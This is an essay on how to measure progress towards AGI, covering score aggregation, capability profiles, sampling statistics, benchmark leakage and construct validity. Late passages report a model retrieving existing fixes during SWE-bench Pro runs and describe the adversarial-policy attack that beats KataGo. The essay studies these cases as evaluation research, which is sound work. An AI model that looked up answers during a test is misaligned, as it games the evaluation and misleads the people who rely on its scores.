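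Those weights do not solve the problem he starts from. They give storing memories 7%, down from 10%, so a system that was perfect at everything else but had no lasting memory would score 93 instead of 90. GPT-5 would rise from 57 to about 64. Reynolds presents the numbers as a starting point that others may revise, and a different set could give memory more weight. But any weighted average lets strengths make up for a missing ability, and changing the weights only changes by how much.

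Reynolds also considers whether abilities last. In his example, a model scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems a day later in a fresh session. He suggests retesting systems after delays and without their usual aids, then correlating the old and new profiles. The correlation would show whether the pattern of strengths had changed, but not whether performance had fallen overall. If all ten scores fell by half, it would still be perfect, so testers would also have to report the scores.

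### Averages that count weak scores more heavily

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domain scores and changes the average. He uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, the mean is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. Fourati did not want to pick a single value of p, so he takes the average height of the curve between −1 and 1:

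½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1.

A system with the same score in every domain has a flat curve, and its final score equals its ordinary average. The more uneven a system's scores are, the faster its curve drops as p decreases.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
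| Fourati's combined score | 7% | 24% |

Fourati starts from an average of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published 57%. By his measure, GPT-5 was about a quarter of the way to AGI instead of more than halfway. He also calculates that if a future model raised its score for storing memories from 0% to 30% and changed nothing else, the ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

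That jump is somewhat suspect because a geometric mean is zero whenever one of the scores is zero, and GPT-5 had a zero. Fourati gets 16% only by replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would have been about 39%, and with a millionth of a millionth it would have been about 4%. Nobody can measure an ability finely enough to choose between these substitutes. The combined score depends much less on the substitute, because for GPT-5 most of it comes from values of p above zero.

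The combined score has a different weakness. It comes close to giving each domain a veto, though it isn't presented that way. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would get about 38%, less than a system that managed only 40% in every domain. This ranking is defensible if the missing ability is essential, but few people would choose the second system to help them with their work.

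As evidence for his measure, Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of Chollet's puzzles. This is weak support, because two numbers on unrelated scales can be close by accident. The puzzles test mainly one kind of reasoning, and the same model would have scored differently if their designers had made them easier or harder.

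The problem of unrelated scales is worse in Fourati's other test, which combines 17 public benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%, not far below its ordinary average of about 72%. It looks far more balanced than GPT-5 did, but none of the benchmarks tests long-term memory, so lacking it doesn't lower a model's score. Fourati acknowledges that such a score can't measure progress towards AGI unless the tasks cover every essential ability.

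The same 17 scores also show how one difficult benchmark can dominate a combined score. GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 58% against 57%, but Claude leads by about 17% to 11% on the harmonic mean. Much of that gap comes from a test of finding things on computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. That may be a real weakness. But both models' harmonic means are low chiefly because of very hard contest mathematics problems, on which they scored 1.0% and 1.6%. Most educated adults would probably get none of these right. Giving great weight to low scores makes sense only if a low score means the system lacks something people have.

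Finally, the result depends on how finely testers divide the abilities. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning, with full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds, half marks for spotting patterns, and zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati shows that a geometric mean of these parts comes to 19% or 5%, depending on whether it uses the paper's weights. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated. He may be right, but anyone who splits abilities finely enough will find a zero in every profile, and a strict rule will then fail every system.

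### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues do not add up the scores. They divide cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the others. For each faculty, they want tasks that developers have never seen and that an independent party has checked. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and include some that are easy for people but hard for machines.

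Testers would then report the system's percentile in each faculty among adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results.

| Profile | What they conclude | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median in one or more faculties | The system has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in at least some real situations | Which situations, and how badly |
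| Above the median in all ten | It can match at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations | Whether it will do well in all of them |
| 99th percentile in all ten | It can match almost anyone in the sample across all the faculties | Whether it matches the full range of human ability, which needs further scrutiny |

They do not call any of the three "AGI", but they do write that a system lagging behind people in even one faculty clearly could not match the generality of human intelligence. In effect, a shortfall in any one faculty is enough to reject a claim of human-level generality, but they give no matching rule for accepting one.

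A system slightly above the median in every faculty beats "at least half of the sample" in each one, but not the same half each time. Suppose scores follow a normal distribution and every pair of the ten faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The system would then beat only about one person in eleven on all ten, or about one in a thousand if the faculties were unrelated. With the 0.5 correlation, about ten people in eleven would themselves be below the median in at least one faculty, so most ordinary adults would have the profile that Burnell and colleagues associate with significant weaknesses.

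Scoring at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties supports a firmer conclusion, that the system does at least as well as 90% of the sample in every faculty, however the faculties are correlated. At most 1% of the sample can beat it in each faculty, so at most 10% can beat it in any of the ten. To guarantee the same for half the sample, a system would need to reach the 95th percentile in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample at each faculty. They point out that the uncertainty of such a maximum is hard to estimate. The maximum depends on one person's result and tends to rise as testers recruit more people.

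Strong results can still compensate for weak ones within each faculty in this scheme. Burnell and colleagues leave the scoring method open, but the simplest they mention combines the results of all the tasks in a faculty. Their memory faculty includes both general knowledge and remembering particular events, so a model that knows far more facts than any person but forgets every conversation might score above the median for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing new memories as a separate domain, in which they would give the same model a zero. Tests of Burnell and colleagues' learning faculty might expose the problem if they checked what the system retained afterwards.

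So far the profiles show hypothetical systems. When Google announced the framework in March 2026, Burnell and colleagues named five faculties with especially large gaps in the available tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Without them, nobody could show that a real system scores above the median in all ten faculties.

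The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic and education policy, also keeps its scales separate. Its AI Capability Indicators, still a trial version, cover nine areas: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each area has five levels, but the OECD gives no overall score and sets no level at which a system becomes an AGI. Before the current models came out, the experts who wrote the scales put the leading language models at level 3 for language and ChatGPT 4o at level 2 for social interaction.

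Keeping the nine scales separate avoids having to weigh language against dexterity, but abilities within each scale still have to be weighed against each other. For social interaction, the OECD puts both ChatGPT and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2, although their strengths are nearly opposite. ChatGPT has a good social memory but no body and no sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. For problem solving, the experts declined to give language models a single level. The models could take in problems stated in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could reliably solve were closer to level 1.

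### Being reliable on easy tasks

All the measures so far assess unevenness between abilities. The metric in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) instead assesses unevenness between tasks of similar difficulty. The paper starts from the fact that nobody can solve everything, since brains and computers have limited resources. It calls an agent fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, even if that level is low. A simple household assistant that never failed at easy requests would be very general but not very capable.

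The calculation needs a difficulty h for every task. Let ψ(h) be the share of tasks at difficulty h that the agent solves. Capability is the area under this curve,

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

To find out whether the successes lie at the easy end, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also calculate M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, which is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks. They define spread as

S = √(2M − Ψ²),

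and generality as 1/S.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One agent solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder. Another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5. For the first agent, M is 12.5, so the spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. For the second, M is 25, so the spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. An ordinary average would be the same for both, although the first agent's performance is much easier to predict.

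An agent that looks balanced across tasks can look less so once we check which items it fails. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two agents that each solve 62.5% of 24 items. One has similar scores on all six tasks, and the other has very good scores on some and zero on two. The first looks more balanced, but it fails every item in one subject area, including the easy ones, while the second fails only the hardest items.

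They applied the measure to people, animals and machines. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs continued series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. These programs solved some hard series that followed such patterns but missed simple ones that did not. On a different test, with much larger samples, simple learning programs were more general than people of similar capability. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the more capable were no less general, since the correlation between capability and generality was only 0.03.

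This measure is appealing as a test for declaring AGI because it picks out the failures people find most disturbing. Few people would fault a system for failing a problem that experts also fail to solve, but many would object if it solved that problem and then miscounted the chairs in a photograph.

However, these scores depend on how difficulty is defined. When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers, the most general program under one definition of difficulty was not the most general under another. The problem is more serious with AI systems because a task that is easy for people may be hard for a machine. Testers who base difficulty on human results will find many failures on "easy" tasks, but if they use the results of other AI systems instead, the same tasks may count as hard and failing them may barely affect the score.

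A generality score is also useless without the capability score. A program that fails every task has a spread of zero, so the formula gives it infinite generality. An earlier paper on the measure, *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), acknowledges that two systems can have the same generality and behave very differently.

### Should one weak ability block the verdict?

The best argument for a veto is that most work needs several abilities together. Suppose each task needs three of ten abilities, chosen at random, and a system completes a task only if all three work. Suppose also that its score on each ability is the independent chance that the ability works. The uneven system from the earlier example, with nine abilities at 0.95 and one at 0.10, then has an 86% chance of completing a task that doesn't need its weak ability and a 9% chance of completing one that does. A single weak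 ability therefore makes the system unlikely to complete any given task in the 30% that need it.

If testers count a task as passed when the system succeeds at least half the time, the uneven system passes 70% of tasks. It would fail a pass mark of 90% without any special rule about weak abilities. The even system, with 0.80 on everything, has a 51% chance of success on each task, so it narrowly passes them all. If passing meant succeeding 80% of the time, the uneven system would still pass 70% of the tasks, but the even system would pass none.

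A high pass mark on a well-chosen set of tasks might therefore exclude most of the systems that a veto would. But benchmark tasks are often poorly chosen. A system without lasting memory can pass thousands of tests that each take one sitting, because none of them requires it to remember anything from an earlier session. A separate minimum score for lasting memory would exclude that system.

One objection to a veto is that some items on these lists may not be essential. Hendrycks and colleagues test how well a system keeps a musical beat and how many circles it can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds. GPT-5 scored zero on both. It would be absurd to deny that a system is AGI for either reason, especially since many intelligent people have no sense of rhythm and some lack a whole ability, such as sight. Such items have little effect on an average because each is worth one point, but any one of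 them could decide the result under a strict veto.

A veto also depends on where testers set the minimum. In September 2026, the consultancy Forrester judged that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was an AGI, though only a "competent" one. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* requires three abilities: learning for oneself, collaborating and building tools. Forrester found that Astra's learning lasted only for a session and judged that this just crossed its threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat learning as necessary for AGI, but they give no points for memories that disappear with the session, so the same weakness would keep a system below 100 on their scale.

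The harness software used to run a test can also determine whether a system meets a minimum score. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). If the minimum were 75%, Astra would pass only in the second harness.

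Requiring a low minimum score in a few abilities seems more defensible than either taking a plain average or demanding human parity in everything. The minimum should apply to abilities whose absence would spoil a large share of ordinary tasks. Storing new memories probably qualifies, since so much work continues from one day to the next, while keeping a beat does not. Many other abilities are harder to classify. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still need to show how each faculty affects performance in real situations. Reynolds describes an experiment that would help, in which researchers weaken one ability in an AI system and measure how far its other results fall. Doing this to people would be unethical, and outsiders would struggle to do it to a commercial model, but developers could try it on their own models.

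## What passing the tested tasks shows about the untested ones

Morris and colleagues use a system's success on most of a benchmark to draw a conclusion about untested tasks. Pollsters do something similar when they interview a thousand voters to estimate how millions will vote. This works because they choose the voters at random, or try to. Testers can use the same mathematics to estimate a system's pass rate on untested tasks, provided they draw the benchmark's tasks at random from all the tasks they want to know about.

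### A perfect score

Suppose testers draw n tasks at random from a very large pool and the system passes all of them. Let p be the share of the pool that it would fail. The chance of passing one random task is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a perfect score would take remarkable luck. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make the perfect score less than 5% likely. The largest value left is the solution of

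(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the rule of three. For 300 tasks, the exact formula gives 0.99% and the shortcut gives 1%. A system with a perfect score on 300 random tasks might therefore still fail one in a hundred of the others. To rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand, testers would need about 3,000 passes in a row.

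Drug researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first appearance in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups, such as one age group. Subgroups matter for AGI too, because if the 300 tasks cover ten abilities equally, each ability has only 30 tasks. A system that passes all 30 could still fail almost 10% of the untested tasks for that ability.

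*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that a count of zero means little unless researchers looked thoroughly for harm. For an AI system, the meaning of a perfect score depends on how reliably graders catch failures. If they miss half of them, a perfect score on 300 tasks is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 2%, instead of 1%.

### Scores near the pass mark

A system that passes 270 of 300 random tasks scores exactly 90%, but its true pass rate, meaning the share of the whole pool that it would pass, may be higher or lower. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. One good choice is the Wilson interval, which for an observed pass rate q is

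[q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 270 passes it runs from 86.1% to 92.9%, so the result doesn't show whether the system is above or below a 90% mark.

The more familiar formula, q ± 1.96√(q(1 − q)/n), gives nearly the same answer here but fails badly at the extremes. If a system passes every task, the margin of error is zero, as though the test had proved the system perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 results from small benchmarks with known true pass rates. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals from the familiar formula contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson for pass-or-fail results.

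To be confident that the true rate exceeds 90%, testers need the whole interval to lie above 90%. How far above 90% the score must be depends on the number of tasks.

| Random tasks | Passes needed to show a true rate above 90% | Score needed | Failure rate still possible after a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 281 | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 919 | 91.9% | 0.3% |
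| 10,000 | 9,059 | 90.6% | 0.03% |

With 300 tasks, the score has to be 3.7 points above the mark. A system with a true pass rate of 92% would reach that score only about one time in six. But if testers accept any score of at least 90%, a system with a true rate of 88% would also pass about one time in six. Whoever sets the pass mark has to decide whether it is worse to reject a system that is good enough or to accept one that isn't, or else add more tasks.

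Benchmark developers seldom report this uncertainty. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Chance also affects whether a system passes a task. Burnell and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly when the same system repeats the same task. If a system succeeds 70% of the time on every task and gets three independent attempts at each, it passes about 97% of tasks when one success is enough and about 34% when all three attempts must succeed.

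### Kinds of task that never came up

A random sample can also help us estimate how much it has missed. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to do this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953.

Suppose testers collect 1,000 random requests that people make of an assistant and sort them by kind, such as translating a menu or planning a funeral. They find 120 kinds that appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next request will be of a kind missing from the sample is

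(kinds seen exactly once)/(sample size) = 120/1,000 = 12%.

When each request in the sample is compared with the other 999, 120 have no match of the same kind. So 12% of the requests were new compared with all the others, and the next request should be new about as often. This estimate doesn't measure how many unseen kinds there are. There could be two hundred or two million, as long as people ask for one of them about 12% of the time.

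*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the estimate's error. With 95% confidence, the estimate is off by at most 1/N + 2.42√((ln 80)/N) for N independently sampled requests. That is 16 percentage points with 1,000 requests, which is more than the estimate itself, and 1.6 points with 100,000. The bound has to hold for every possible mix of requests, so the error will usually be much smaller.

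If the 1,000 requests are also the test, and nobody has prepared the system for them, its pass rate already allows for rare kinds. The one-off requests stand in for the kinds that did not come up. The 12% becomes a problem when testers turn the sample into a fixed benchmark and developers work on the kinds it contains. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a system's overall accuracy into a part for situations with enough examples and a part for those without. Applying the same split here, suppose the system passes 95% of requests of the listed kinds and an unknown share a of the others. Its overall pass rate is

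0.88 × 0.95 + 0.12a = 0.836 + 0.12a.

The system's overall pass rate could be anywhere from 83.6% to 95.6%. It exceeds 90% only if the system passes more than 53% of the unlisted kinds, and no one can infer that from the benchmark score.

All of this depends on what counts as a kind. Pal and colleagues sorted public recordings from motion sensors that people wore during everyday activities. They got 14 kinds when they sorted by activity alone, and 78 when they also sorted by sensor tilt and movement intensity. They also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code, and about 95% of the admissions had a diagnosis that appeared fewer than five times.

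For an AI assistant, "writing a letter" could likewise be one kind of task or millions. The useful divisions are those that affect whether the system succeeds. Testers often can't know these in advance, because a difference that people barely notice may greatly affect a machine's performance.

### Which tasks to draw from

Nobody can draw at random from all cognitive tasks, because nobody has a list of them. Even with a list, testers would have to decide how often each task should come up. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task. Ten common kinds each make up 9% of requests, and the other 90 kinds together make up 10%. System A fails 30 of the rare kinds, and system B fails two of the common ones.

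| System | Pass rate if every kind counts equally | Pass rate if every request counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| A, fails 30 rare kinds | 70% | 97% |
| B, fails two common kinds | 98% | 82% |

With a pass mark of 90%, only B qualifies as generally intelligent when counting kinds of task, and only A qualifies when counting requests. Both methods are reasonable, since the first fits the idea of generality as a wide range of abilities and the second predicts how often users will be disappointed. Records of real requests are biased, though, because people stop asking an assistant for things it has got wrong, so a sample of current requests will overstate how well the system performs.

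Legg once worked on a mathematical answer to the weighting problem. With the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, he defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as a sum over all computable environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is how well the agent does in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment. Simple environments get the most weight. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which Legg and Hutter call the "reference machine". An environment that needs 20 bits on one machine and 30 on another gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less weight on the second.

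In Patel's interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg conceded that the reference machine is a free parameter that changes the weighting of all the tasks, and he called the choice unresolved. He added that nobody can compute K exactly. He suggested choosing a machine that emphasises the kinds of environment people live in. This would make the measure more meaningful to people, but somebody would still have to decide which environments those are and how much each should count, which is the same judgement Morris and colleagues left open when they declined to choose the tasks.

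A system's score also depends on the mix of easy and hard cases within a task. *AGI-Elo* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates AI models and test cases on a common scale, similar to chess ratings. In one example, the best AI system has a 99.4% chance of success on an easy case, then 94.7%, 76.0% and 17.2% on three progressively harder ones. The system would score about 72% on a benchmark with equal numbers of cases at these four levels, but about 95% if the proportions were 70%, 20%, 8% and 2% from easiest to hardest.

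Testers could report the pass rate under several weightings. A system that clears the mark under all of them has a much stronger claim than one that clears it only under a particular weighting. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks chose at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks, and 7.0% chose all of them that way. Another 12.3% relied entirely on datasets that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its writers pick numbers that are easy to work with, so a good result is weak evidence that a student can solve problems with awkward ones.

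### Benchmark items that resemble one another

The confidence limits also require the results on different tasks to be independent. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage or based on the same template. If 300 questions fall into 30 groups of ten, and a system that can answer one question in a group can always answer the other nine, a perfect score amounts to 30 independent passes. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 10% instead of 1%.

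Usually the questions in a group are only partly alike. If ρ is the correlation between results within a group and m is the number of questions in it, the 300 questions carry about as much information as

300/[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten questions in a group and a correlation of 0.3, that is 81. The interval for a score of 90% then stretches from about 82% to 95%. Corrections of this kind exist for the familiar formula, but Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from both the corrected and the uncorrected versions were unreliable with few questions.

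Whole benchmarks also resemble one another, though less obviously. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored answer, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. If a system is weak at long jobs with no single right answer, adding another twenty exams with stored answers will narrow the confidence interval but won't make testers any more likely to notice the weakness.

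### Leaked tasks and training to the test

Random sampling also fails when developers know the tasks. They may write practice material that closely resembles a benchmark, or the benchmark's own questions may end up in the training data. Either way, the system does better on the tested tasks than on the rest of the pool. Suppose a third of a 300-task benchmark has leaked, and the system passes all 100 leaked tasks and 85% of the other 200. It passes 270 tasks and scores 90%, but 85% is the better estimate of how it would do on the untested tasks. A larger benchmark with the same proportion of leaks would narrow the interval around 90% without correcting the error.

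In 2026, there was plenty of evidence that AI models had memorized parts of the tests used to measure them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting results on a popular test of 500 real software bugs. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the bugs. All three could recite the original programmers' fixes or details of the problem descriptions for some of the bugs.

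OpenAI also had engineers review 138 of the bugs that an earlier model had failed to fix consistently. At least 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500, had serious flaws, such as automatic checks that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the fixes might therefore score only about 84%. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A score above 90% on this benchmark would have been better evidence of leaked answers than of skill.

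OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found fewer leaks. But answers can also leak during the test if the harness lets the system look them up. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the programming-tool company Cursor, reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. The model's score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the projects' histories and restricted the internet.

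Newly written tasks help check whether a model's score depends on having seen the test before. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro, scored zero on a new set called DeepSWE. The DeepSWE tasks are also harder, so leaks cannot account for all of the drop. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by testing two models on 89 DeepSWE tasks and on versions with slightly changed requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some changes may have made a task harder, but drops of this size suggest that part of the original scores came from familiarity with the tasks.

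Qin and colleagues also looked for leaks in base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a question from a benchmark and let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test with their correct answers, including a misspelling of "example". It reproduced 96% of a well-known set of programming problems and 80% of a set of school mathematics problems in this way.

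When Qin and colleagues marked as wrong every question that a model had reproduced, one model's average over 20 benchmarks dropped from 85.2 to 68.6, and it went from first to last among the four models they compared. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. This method can understate a model's ability, since the model might have answered a leaked question correctly without the leak. But it also misses any question that a model has memorised but does not recite.

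Finding a leak doesn't show how much it raised the score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leaked answers with 2,048 programming tasks created for the experiment, each with four possible answers and no way to work out the right one. For each of two models and two programming languages, Singh trained one copy on the answers to half the tasks and another on the answers to the rest, then compared the two copies on the same task. Copies that hadn't seen the answer were right about 25% of the time, as expected from guessing. Having seen it raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points.

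Rewording the tasks hardly changed the effect, and restructuring them more deeply still left gains of 2.8 to 5.6 points, so testers can't make a leaked benchmark safe by paraphrasing it. The numbers don't transfer to other benchmarks, because the effect varied between models and Singh repeated each answer 32 times during training.

### Does the test measure the ability it names?

A test can measure the wrong ability even when its tasks are new and randomly drawn. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A high score on arithmetic word problems shows "mathematical reasoning" only if a system needs mathematical reasoning to get it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care about a mathematics benchmark because they want to know whether the system can do mathematics when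 it prepares their taxes.

Psychologists check construct validity partly by comparing scores across tests. Scores on two tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), while scores on tests of unrelated abilities should not (discriminant validity). Discriminant validity is difficult to check in language models because larger models tend to do better at nearly everything. Scores on a reasoning test and a vocabulary test may correlate simply because both increase with model size.

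Kearns found this problem in a large set of public results. When he used the standard method from psychology to extract the abilities behind the scores, one dominant factor appeared that seemed to be mostly a stand-in for model size. He then built a statistical model that accounted for size separately. Its predictions for tests left out of the fitting were more accurate than those of an established method from computer science. Results on tested tasks can therefore support some predictions about untested ones, but this requires a model of what the tests have in common, which a single high score doesn't provide.

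Many benchmarks come without evidence of this kind. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles and found that 53.4% presented some evidence of construct validity. That count is generous, because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured what users want. Almost half of the articles that defined the ability they tested used a contested definition. These figures depend partly on judgement, since two reviewers of the same article agreed only moderately. Poor validity can also lower scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a strict answer format, so a correct answer could be marked wrong because of its punctuation.

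Even tests that claim to measure intelligence itself can be poor guides to untested tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares results on Chollet's ARC puzzles with results on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers. People did not always prefer the models that did better on the puzzles, and the paper reports that puzzle scores were also a poor guide to performance across everyday uses. People's preferences are an imperfect measure of competence, so the first comparison doesn't discredit the puzzles, but it does make it risky to use them in place of tests of ordinary work. Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

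### What a high score supports

Suppose testers describe a pool of tasks, specify how often each kind should come up, draw 1,000 new ones at random, keep them secret and check the grading. If the system passes 960, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 97.0%, so the testers can say with some confidence that it would pass more than 94% of that pool in that harness. They can also compare it with another system that took the same test. Both conclusions are useful, and hardly any published benchmark result supports them as firmly.

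Leaked test material and special preparation usually raise scores, so if a system still does poorly on a well-known benchmark, the weakness is probably real, as long as the questions and grading are sound. A high score on the same benchmark is harder to interpret because it could come from ability or from familiarity with the test.

Even the ideal test doesn't cover tasks outside the pool. Its result extends to them only if testers have reason to think they depend on abilities the test measured. Testers often have good reason to think this about people, since someone who can plan a wedding can probably plan a conference. Chollet objected to counting tasks on the grounds that the same reasoning fails for a machine that developers have prepared for particular jobs.

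A high pass rate also doesn't show that the remaining failures are "specialized or atypical", as Morris and colleagues assume. A random sample will probably include frequent tasks, but it can miss ordinary tasks that each person needs only rarely. Suppose a typical adult asks an assistant for help ten times a day, and one of those requests each year is to file a tax return. Tax returns are then one request in 3,650, and a random sample of 300 requests has a 92% chance of containing none. A system could get a perfect score on that sample and still be unable to file a tax return, which almost every adult in the pool needs done.

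## Failures found outside the tested set

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of advanced mathematics problems. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing that day with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. By November, researchers had published tests of simple skills, such as counting objects in a picture, on which Astra often failed. These failures don't invalidate the mathematics score, but they are relevant to a claim of general intelligence, which also covers tasks outside the launch announcement.

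Testers can miss a failure in four ways. They may not have tested an ability at all. They may have tested it, but not with the unusual input that exposes a weakness. They may have tried a task only once when the system fails it one time in ten. Or the system may fail only under conditions the test didn't include, such as different software or a longer job.

### An ability that tests left out

People can't solve every visual problem at a glance. To follow one rope through a tangle, they look, move along the rope and look again. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) calls this active observation and argues that vision benchmarks hardly measured it, because models could often answer the questions from a single description of the picture. Models scored close to the maximum on several of those benchmarks.

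In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test with 17 types of task that require looking at a picture repeatedly, with five pictures for each type. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per picture. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% and got nothing right on 11 types. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which led most rankings for reasoning and coding, scored 3.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% with its reasoning turned off, and raising it to the maximum added only eight percentage points at nearly a hundred times the cost.

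The gap was not a complete surprise, since models had failed in earlier tests at visual tasks that children can do. But those tests did not show which ability was missing, and a developer could have treated each failure as isolated.

Zhang and colleagues ran their tests before Astra came out. *HumanSightBench* (2026), published in November, includes Astra and divides visual perception into 21 abilities. Astra came first outright in 11 and tied for first in three. The models as a group did worst at counting, with scores from 4.6% to 27.5%, so counting remained a weakness even with a much stronger model.

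Whether a missing ability refutes a claim of general intelligence depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues consider failure at "several tasks" enough to refute a rating. Failing at 17 tasks such as tracing a rope or counting patches of grass seems to meet that standard, since nearly all sighted people can do them. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), Astra and two other leading models did even worse, failing every test task in a set of simulated robot jobs. That result counts for little under the same definition, which makes physical tasks optional.

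### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a trick

The best-documented failures on unusual inputs come from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any person. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see its internal settings. It learned only from its own moves in those games, so it learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play well.

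Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version that did not look ahead. They then blocked that trick and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured all of it. This adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined about 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which its play is superhuman. In a smaller test of 50 games, the adversary still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

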